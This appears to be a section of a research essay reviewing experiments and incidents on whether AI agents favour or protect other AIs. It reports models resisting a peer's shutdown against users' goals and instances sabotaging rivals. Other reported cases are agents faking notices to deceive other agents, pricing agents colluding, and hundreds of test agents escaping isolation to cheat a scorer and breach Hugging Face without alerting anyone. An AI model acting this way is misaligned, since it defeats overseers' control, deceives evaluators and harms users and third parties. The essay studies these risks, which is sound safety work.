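The best-known evidence that models will try to help each other, rather than just follow another AI's answers or prefer its prose, comes from Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They gave models ordinary tasks in settings where another model was about to be shut down. All the models they tested, including GPT-5.2, two Claude models, two Gemini models and three Chinese models, sometimes acted to protect the other model, against the goals users had given them. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the instructions never mentioned protecting anyone. The models learned about the other system from documents they came across while working.

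The documents described the model's relationship with the AI that was in danger, and models resisted the shutdown more often when they had worked well with the other system. Headlines that presented this as machines standing up for machines were therefore incomplete. The models' behaviour is closer to that of the Union soldiers who stayed with companies of their neighbours than to that of a movement of strangers who share a label. The effect of past cooperation also fits the view that people favour those who are likely to reciprocate, although a model about to be shut down has little chance to do so.

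The experiments by Potter and colleagues therefore do not show whether it mattered that the other system was an AI. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post their work, tested this. The replicators used five of the same models and again found that models protected a peer, and did so more after a good working relationship. They then replaced the AI that might be shut down with a human employee who might be fired. Across the models tested, the rate of protection did not differ significantly between the AI and the human.

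If that is right, these experiments have measured loyalty to a colleague. In Böhm and colleagues' terms, a model that protects a human colleague as readily as an AI one has α about equal to γ, so it shows no group favouritism. It may have learned from stories and workplace anecdotes that decent people stand up for their workmates, and apply this to any colleague. Or it may be generally reluctant to let anyone come to harm.

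The result needs caution because a difference that is not significant may still exist. Suppose a model's true rate of protecting a colleague is 40% for AIs and 30% for humans. With a hundred trials of each, a standard test would miss the difference about two times in three. The harms also differ, since a person who loses a job can find another, whereas a model that is shut down may never run again. A model that weighed AIs and humans equally might therefore be expected to resist the shutdown more, and equal resistance might hide a bias in favour of the human. But someone who thinks that firing a person does more harm than switching off a program would conclude from the same numbers that the model favoured the AI.

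The replicators also tested several sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, from 2 billion parameters upwards. Larger versions tended to protect peers less, though the decline was not steady. The behaviour may not disappear as models improve, since Potter and colleagues found it in some of the most capable models of their time.

This evidence is only partly reassuring for a developer who uses one model to check another, because a checker that shields a colleague out of friendship causes the same trouble as one that shields it out of loyalty to AIs. If friendship is the cause, the developer can use checkers that have never worked with the systems they check and know as little as possible about them. Accounting firms rotate auditors for the same reason. If loyalty to AIs were the cause, unfamiliar checkers would be no better, and the developer would have to rely on people or simpler software.

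### Which AI, and in what role

Most of these experiments treat other AIs as interchangeable. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead told each model which model it was dealing with. Their Anthropic study tested Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, and recent versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok in seven work settings. In one setting, the model managed another agent whose code had attracted abusive comments, and could comfort it or complain about the reviewer. In another, it saw messages from an agent struggling with a mathematical proof. In a third, a user asked it to design an experiment that might be unpleasant for the model under study.

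Claude and Gemini were kinder to models from their own family than to other models, while Grok was less kind to another Grok. Averaged over all settings, the gap between how a model treated its own family and how it treated others was at most 13 percentage points, but in a single setting one model's behaviour could differ by up to 75 points depending on which model it was dealing with.

Cassel and colleagues do not know why. A model might identify with its family, or treat a shared name as a sign of membership, as Lee's agents did with Kappa and Tilon. It might also have better reason to trust a relative, because it can expect a model with similar training to reason as it does. None of these explanations easily fits the exception. But the five models together treated Grok worst and Gemini best, so a model's name seems to carry a reputation, and Grok may have shared the generally low opinion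 of Grok.

Models did not usually explain the difference. When Claude dealt with another Claude, it acknowledged that this influenced it in about 10% of cases and denied it in 3%. In most cases it did not mention the other model's identity, so reading a model's account of its decisions would be a poor way to find this bias.

The other agent's role also made a large difference. In 43% of cases, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an agent they managed, but they supported a struggling peer in only 14%. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may feel responsible for those who work under it. The two settings differ in other ways, but the gap between them is more than twice any average gap between family and non-family. Kimi behaved about the same in both settings, and Grok almost never offered comfort in either.

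Kind behaviour towards a model does not prove concern for it. Cassel and colleagues point out that a model might object to an unpleasant experiment because it avoids anything that looks like harm, whoever the victim is. The replication of the shutdown experiments raises the same alternative explanation, which would also account for kindness to people.

The family results also bear on how AIs might divide. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models followed a wrong answer from GPT models 6.9% of the time, less often than they followed one from humans (11.8%). The comparison is rough, because the figures come from separate versions of the experiment and the models did not choose between a human and a rival AI. Still, it fits the idea that the situation decides which group membership matters. Another company's model would have been a fellow AI when the researchers divided participants into AIs and humans,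 but it was an outsider when they divided them into families.

Developers often use one version of a model to check another, so within a single company a shared model family could be a more serious problem than a shared label. A developer could use a rival's model as the checker instead. On this evidence, a rival's model would have less of a tie to the system it checks, and some might even be slightly prejudiced against it.

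### How a small bias can spread

Most of these effects are small when a single model makes a single decision, but they might grow among many agents that keep influencing each other. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* by simulating 100 simple learning programs. Each program holds opinions on a set of yes-or-no questions and tracks how much it trusts every other program. At each step, one program states an opinion to another. The hearer trusts the speaker more if they agree and less if they don't. It also moves its own opinion towards a speaker it trusts and away from one it distrusts.

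Caticha and colleagues gave each program an arbitrary label, A or B, and made some of them biased. Let h measure how far the hearer agrees with what it has heard, with negative numbers for disagreement. A biased hearer replaces h with

h + b, if the speaker has the same label

h − b, if the speaker has the other label

where b is the strength of the bias. Suppose that a hearer mildly disagrees with a statement, so that h is −0.3, and that b is 0.5. If the speaker shares its label, the hearer registers 0.2 and trusts the speaker a little more, as though the two had agreed. If the speaker has the other label, it registers −0.8 and trusts the speaker a good deal less. The same remark has strengthened one relationship and damaged the other. Because distrust pushes a hearer's opinions away from the speaker's, the two are then more likely to disagree next time, and trust falls further.

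Even without any bias, the population splits into two camps whose members trust each other and distrust the other side, but the camps are unrelated to the labels. If a large enough share of the population has a strong enough bias, the camps match the labels, and the As share one set of opinions while the Bs hold the opposite ones. If the bias is strong but only part of the population has it, trust follows the labels but opinions do not, so an A trusts other As even though the As as a group have no distinctive view.

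To test whether real models update their opinions in this way, Caticha and colleagues presented a language model with invented evidence and with speakers of varying reliability. Its opinion moved in the direction their formula predicted in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust moved in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712. They did not test whether a population of language models forms camps. They suggest that a mild preference among AI systems for their own output could act like b, and that a large enough mixture of people and AIs might then split into human and AI camps.

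This possibility is worth testing, but the simulation's formula treats the two labels symmetrically, adding to agreement within a group exactly what it subtracts across groups. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models gave AIs a little extra credit and did not reliably discount humans, so the pressure separating AIs from people may be weaker than the simulation assumes. The assumption of symmetry better fits the division into Blue and Green, or into rival model families. If a population of agents does split, the evidence so far points to a split between groups of AIs at least as much as to one between AIs and people.

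Tests of single models could overstate or understate the bias of a group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can magnify a bias that individual models already have, create one that none of them had, or reverse their preferences. The outcome also depends on the number of models, though not in proportion to it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* recommends a precaution that doesn't require predicting the outcome, which is to have each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. Labels that mark the others as AIs, humans or Group Green then can't affect an agent's first judgement.

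## Whether favour survives conflicting goals and real costs

Most of the favours tested so far require a model to give up very little, so they can't show whether favouring other AIs would override its other goals. The most informative cases are those in which AIs have incompatible goals, or one has to neglect its own work to help another.

### Copies of one model at war

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three instances of a single Claude model had to rewrite the same piece of Python software, each in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. The instances did not know about each other at the start. The researchers let them work for four hours, and ran 120 episodes for each model.

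With every model Anthropic tested, the instances soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They locked rivals out of the system, kept shutting down rivals' programs and disguised their own. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one instance locked out the rest, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a way out. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or not at all.

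These instances shared far more than the label "AI", and they still fought, which is evidence against the idea that AIs will side with each other whatever their goals. But Anthropic does not report that the instances knew they were fighting copies of themselves, and an instance can't be loyal to fellow AIs that it hasn't recognised. One instance of Mythos Preview, considering whether to lock out its rivals, worried about harming "real colleagues", so it may have taken them for people.

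Some of the fighting may also have come from poor coordination. *CooperBench* (2026) tests two coding agents as they add different features to the same program. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time when they worked in pairs. If agents get in each other's way even when their goals are compatible, agents with conflicting goals can start fighting without much hostility.

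The truces are equally weak evidence of loyalty. They often began when instances realised that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. The instances then apologised, cleaned up their sabotage and asked a person to intervene. Two employees who discovered that their managers had given them opposite orders would probably do the same. More skilled models were not always better at making peace, since Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating.

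In several episodes, Mythos 5 instances settled the matter with a tournament, agreeing to compare how well the software performed in each language and let the winner keep it. The instance working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

An instance could agree to a tournament without caring about the others. Suppose finishing its version is worth 10 to each instance, and fighting on gives each a 20% chance of doing so, because the fight may never end. Fighting is then worth 2. A fair tournament gives each a one-in-three chance, worth about 3.3, so agreeing is better even if w is zero. The losers' later behaviour is harder to explain. Once they knew the result, keeping their word was worth nothing to them, while fighting again might still have been worth 2. Perhaps they had a habit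 of keeping agreements, or judged that their users would prefer working software to an endless fight. They may also have cared about the other instances, but no human took part, so we can't tell whether they would have conceded to a person as readily. Whatever the reason, the agreement left two users without what they had asked for, and those users had no say in it.

Cooperation came more easily when every agent could profit from it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. This fits Ruthenis's argument that AIs could ally without loyalty, since p·r alone explains the cooperation and the customers bear the cost.

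Instances of one model that always choose alike can't exploit each other, but they can still all make a choice that leaves them worse off. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, yet they all settled on the same strategy and refused to cooperate at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

### Neglecting one's own work to help

A shortage of computing time creates a milder conflict than incompatible instructions do. Cassel and colleagues tested such a shortage with models from five developers. Each model had jobs waiting in a shared queue, with just enough capacity to finish them before a deadline. A second agent then arrived, which could run nothing unless the model paused or cancelled some of its jobs. Here b is the second agent's progress and c is the risk of missing the deadline.

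Grok was the most willing to give up places in the queue, followed by GPT, while Claude, Kimi and Gemini were less willing. The most and least generous models were 17 percentage points apart. Grok and GPT were more inclined to share than to comfort, while Claude was more inclined to comfort. The number of sympathetic messages a model sends would therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will make sacrifices for other AIs.

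When the first model refused to make room, some agents tried deception. One Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a fake official notice that the simulation was over, with instructions to cancel its jobs. Agents that received such messages generally recognised them as tricks.

Cassel and colleagues ran a separate test of how willingness to help changes as helping means giving up more, which the job queue did not show. Claude reviewed conversations between agents in which one agent used harsh language towards another. It could intervene, but the researchers told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it did, from none to 200. Claude always intervened when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose. These results cover only three of the test's six conversations, because in the other three the number did not affect how often Claude intervened.

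This looks like a rising c overtaking a fixed w·b, but c in this test was a loss to the other conversations, not to any goal that set Claude apart from the agents it might help. Some of those conversations might also have contained an agent in need of protection, and a supervisor who cared equally about every agent would also hesitate to help one if that meant neglecting 200. The test shows that Claude's help depends on how much the other conversations would lose, but it doesn't show how much of its own success Claude would give up for another AI.

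Cassel and colleagues came closer to measuring that by making Claude choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer. They kept the choice the same and varied how distressed the peer's message sounded across five levels. Claude stayed on its task when the peer showed no distress or a moderate amount, but was extremely likely to abandon it and help when the distress was high. In the inequality, c stayed the same while b appeared to grow, until w·b was large enough. This may be general kindness rather than favour towards other AIs, because the researchers did not run the test with a distressed human.

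An AI agent's name can influence whether another AI helps it, even when helping competes with the helper's own task. In a procurement version of the workplace test, Claude decided whether to give resources to another agent, and the researchers sometimes gave that agent a false name. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when it appeared as Claude Opus 4.8, and to Opus 4.8 15% of the time when it appeared as GPT-5.5. The name had a reliable effect, but the underlying model did not. Claude usually justified helping an apparent Claude as the efficient choice, and refusing others by the need to focus on its own task.

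This is the best evidence in these experiments that a name can change how a model makes sacrifices. But the name belongs to a model family, so the bias divides AIs from each other. Competition can divide them more sharply. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which, under scarcity, Claude models mostly shared, while GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models did so in 50%. Those models are now old, and the setting was a game, but being AIs evidently did not stop some agents from attacking each other.

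### Seven hundred agents

The strongest apparent case of AI solidarity happened by accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave records to researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping such systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why.

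The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and intended to keep them isolated from each other. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to break into by the permitted method. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in a store of software that OpenAI provided. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

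They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without completing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify cheats. OpenAI's scorer did not read those records, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents began calling themselves a "swarm", and some wrote of helping "the collective". They developed mailboxes, vetoes and digital signatures to prevent impersonation. One agent with a large budget of computing time took over the work of an earlier agent with the same task, then sent out hundreds of assignments.

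Some agents also risked their own scores for the others. Several tried to crash the program they needed for their own task to find out whether the system would replace it with an easier one, though they would almost certainly fail if it did not. Other agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers, when they would no longer be running and could not benefit from it.

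Most of these volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and for agents that expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. Suppose passing is worth 10 to each agent, and an experiment ruins the volunteer's attempt but raises the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 others. The others gain 30 in total, so the volunteer needs a w of only c/30.

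| Volunteer's own chance of passing | Cost to the volunteer (c) | Weight on the others' gains (w) needed to volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.017 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.30 |

The agents' decisions roughly fit this pattern. The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer removed its own device minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated to end its run for an experiment but agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". A third agreed to an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise. Pressure of this kind raises s, although the board had little power to punish anyone who refused.

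### Why they joined

Most agents that joined the attack did so out of self-interest. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

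The agents had different tasks, but the tasks did not conflict. One agent's success did not make it harder for another to pass, and a reliable way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, so the incident does not test whether AIs with opposed goals will side with each other. There was also friction on the board when the agents' plans conflicted. One agent found that someone had changed a shared project during an agreed pause, suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious, and set out to reverse the change.

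Shared interests don't explain everything. Olson's argument predicts that agents would leave the work to others, but Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of this, perhaps because the agents were so similar. About 95% of those in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, also made by OpenAI. Instances of one model often decide alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of a project the same name. The 700 agents' behaviour may therefore be closer to one decision repeated hundreds of times than to separate acts of solidarity.

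Training probably contributed to the agents' cooperation. OpenAI reports that it trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities. It also trained the model while agents were using an earlier improvised message board, so the model may have learned that such boards are useful. If so, the agents cooperated partly because their developer had rewarded cooperation, much as a state can teach citizens to think of themselves as one people. Cooperation that came from an untrained feeling for fellow AIs would require a different remedy.

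Expecting something back can explain much of the activity on the board, where agents answered questions and shared tools, and others might share tools in return. It can't explain why some agents sent information after they had nothing left to gain, unless they were following a rule of thumb like the one Yamagishi proposed for people. Conformity may also have mattered. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

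Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have regarded the whole swarm as their own identity. In that case w could be zero, as with Hao and Ho's models that counted an identical deployment as themselves. But the agents' reasoning is some evidence against this, because they compared the benefit to "others" with the effect on their own chances. That would be an odd comparison for an agent that saw no difference between itself and the others.

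Nobody tried to make the agents choose between AIs and people, so their behaviour towards people is hard to interpret. Many understood that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access. Such objections seldom changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Kalyvas's point about defectors applies here, because nobody had offered the agents a channel for reporting or a reason to use it. This may explain their silence better than loyalty does.

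Another weakness of the evidence is that some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and others read the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues relied on the model because the transcripts were so long, and they warn that these readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The results might therefore present the agents too favourably or exaggerate how well they coordinated.

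### The missing experiment

The table compares the main cases on four features that a test of override would need.

| Case | AIs from different developers | Opposed goals | Human as an alternative partner | Price varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewrites of one program | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shared job queue | Yes | Partly: they competed for capacity | No | No |
| Seven wrong answers from AIs or humans | Only as labels | No | Only as a label | No |
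| Hugging Face attack | No | No | No | No |

An experiment with all four would use models from at least two developers, each with a goal that would be harder to reach if the other succeeded. Instructions alone may not create a strong enough goal, since a model that Anthropic tells to use Rust presumably doesn't care about Rust. Researchers could instead train small models to pursue different goals across many tasks, and keep them in a closed setting.

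Each model would then choose, over many rounds, whether to give up progress towards its own goal to help a partner. The partner would sometimes be an AI from the other developer and sometimes a person, with the same goal and the same record of past behaviour in both cases. Cassel and colleagues' false names show why the researchers should vary the partner's label separately from what the partner really is. They would also have to ensure that the model could not expect anything in return for helping.

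The researchers would increase the amount the model must give up to help its partner until it stopped helping. If the partner always gains 10, the extra weight the model gives to AIs is the difference between the most it will give up for an AI and the most it will give up for a human, divided by 10.

| Result | Highest price paid for an AI | Highest price paid for a human | Extra weight on AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
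| The model favours AIs | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The model is equally kind to both | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The model favours humans | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |

Even the first result would show only a modest preference. To test the strongest grade of loyalty, the experiment would have to increase the sacrifice until helping the partner meant giving up the model's goal altogether. It could also measure disloyalty directly, by letting a person offer the model progress towards its goal in exchange for reporting a partner's cheating. If the model needed a larger reward to report an AI than to report a human, the difference would measure its loyalty to AIs.

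Cassel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xie and others, which found that most language-model agents sent less money to AIs than to humans in trust games. This is the opposite of what AI solidarity would predict, but the evidence is limited. Money sent in a trust game is partly an investment, so the models may have expected people to return more, and current models may behave differently.

Models that recognise a test might also hide a preference for AIs, or show one because they think the researchers expect it. Cassel and colleagues' models mentioned the possibility of a test in less than 1% of transcripts, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Setting the choices within long, ordinary tasks would make the loyalty test harder to recognise.
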